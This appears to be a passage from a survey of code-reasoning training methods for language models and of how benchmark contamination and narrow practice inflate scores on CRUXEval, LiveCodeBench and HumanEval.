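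CodeI/O (2025) turned large collections of code into prediction tasks. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model reasons in ordinary language and then predicts a program's output, or an input that would produce a given output. The aim is to teach general skills, such as planning and searching through possibilities, separately from code syntax. *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes a later model trained with reinforcement learning. Its 7-billion-parameter version scored 27% to 40% higher than SemCoder and CodeI/O on input and output prediction. It beat GPT-4o on input prediction but not on output prediction. The model practised the same kind of task in training, so these results are weak evidence of a broader ability.

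Meta's Code World Model is a better test of whether the gains spread, because Meta trained versions with and without the practice data. It collected Python functions from online sources, generated inputs for them, and recorded the local variables after each line ran, which produced more than 120 million traced functions. It also had a language model rewrite traces as step-by-step explanations and kept 75 million whose final output was correct. Such data and recordings of AI agents working on software together made up 30% of the 5 trillion tokens used in mid-training.

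*CWM* compares 8-billion-parameter models that had the same pre-training but different mid-training data. Each row of the table adds one kind of data to the mix used in the row above. The models had a round of supervised fine-tuning before they were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark.

| Mid-training data | CRUXEval output | CRUXEval input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
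| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Execution traces added | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Agent recordings added | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on the traces raised output prediction by 29 points and input prediction by 6. A trace runs forward from input to output, so most of the gain was in the direction the model was trained on. The software-repair score did not improve, although with 500 problems the comparison could have missed a gain of a few points. Treating the CRUXEval score as a measure of general coding ability would greatly overestimate what the traces did for this model.

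Some of the 29 points could still come from leaked functions, because the comparison had no version that removed functions resembling CRUXEval's. K2-Horizon's scan suggests that exact copies are rare in ordinary code, so most of the gain more likely came from practice on millions of other functions.

*CWM* describes filters for other parts of the data that are meant to remove copies. For the agent recordings, the team excluded every repository in SWE-bench, along with its forks. For reinforcement learning, it collected programming contest problems and removed those too similar to test benchmarks, which left 81,000. It measured similarity with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much wording two texts share. The final 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% on LiveCodeBench, but it was trained on those problems as well as on traces, so the score cannot be credited to the traces.

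More recent methods also reward a model for intermediate steps. ExecVerify has the model predict which statement runs next and what value a variable holds. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* objects that ExecVerify scores each of these answers separately, so a model can earn rewards for reasoning that contradicts itself.

Harder tests can show how much of a high CRUXEval score depends on the benchmark's short programs. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that these programs make models look better at reasoning about code than they are, and tests the models on real projects instead. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) chained CRUXEval functions so that the output of one became the input of the next. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 94.1% on single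 functions to 79.1% on chains of two, while independent errors on the two functions would have given about 89%. QwQ-32B, a smaller model, fell from 82.6% to 74.5%, but independent errors would have given a lower score, 68%. The results therefore don't show that chaining consistently lowers accuracy by more than the need to get two functions right would explain.

### Testing on problems newer than the training data

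New test items cannot have leaked into older training data, so *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests each model only on problems from after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not published a cutoff. The benchmark has 612 problems, each recorded with its contest date, from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and August 2024.

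Comparing scores before and after the cutoff can also reveal leaks. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released the model. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from before the end of January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Scores for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large did not change significantly over the months, which suggests that the drops were not due to harder contests. The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady.

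These comparisons are noisy. Two months of contests supply only about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. The number of usable problems also shrinks as the cutoff moves later, unless the organisers keep adding more.

Date-based testing does not detect practice. A model trained on thousands of old contest problems will do better at next month's contest, and its higher score counts as legitimate because the problems are new. In the Code World Model's reinforcement learning, contest programming made up 40% of the tasks at first and 50% later. New problems can also share an algorithm with old ones, as many of the Codeforces duplicates in Olmo 3's data do, and date-based testing does not prevent that overlap.

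LiveCodeBench did reveal narrow practice for another benchmark, HumanEval. Jain and colleagues compared scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests. Base models and closed models did about equally well on both, but many fine-tuned open models did much better on HumanEval+. DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruction model, for example, scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy contest problems. Jain and colleagues suggest that these models were overfitted to HumanEval. Either leaked items or fine-tuning on many short exercises in HumanEval's format, like those used for phi-1, could produce this pattern. The comparison exposed the difference because contest problems have a different format, so it would not expose a model that had practised for contests.

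### What equal practice leaves out

Giving every model the same task training reduces differences in preparation, but a model that has memorised test items can keep its advantage. The training may even increase that advantage, as it did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment with leaked GSM8K and MBPP items.

The practice data needs its own overlap filter, since any test items in it would contaminate every model in the comparison. There must also be enough of it that more practice would no longer help, or models that had practised before would stay ahead. The older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take as some evidence that the practice data was sufficient for those tests. The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH suggest that the same data was not enough for those two.

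The same fine-tuning does not suit every model equally well either. At the standard learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, the Qwen 2 models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two Olmo models lost accuracy, so the researchers used a lower rate for them. All of these were newer models, so poor settings could have hidden a real advantage over older ones. To check, the researchers chose the best of five learning rates for each newer model on MMLU and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models went from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, but the difference was still not significant.

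Compute is another obstacle. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 GPUs, compared with about 400 for the evaluations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that suitable practice data may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks, and that a developer's practice on private data could be hard to match. Outside evaluators also need access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service to train it on the task.

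For open models, evaluators could combine the two checks by fine-tuning every model on contest problems from before a chosen date and testing it on later problems. The date would have to be later than every model's training cutoff, including the cutoff for its fine-tuning data, which developers often do not publish.
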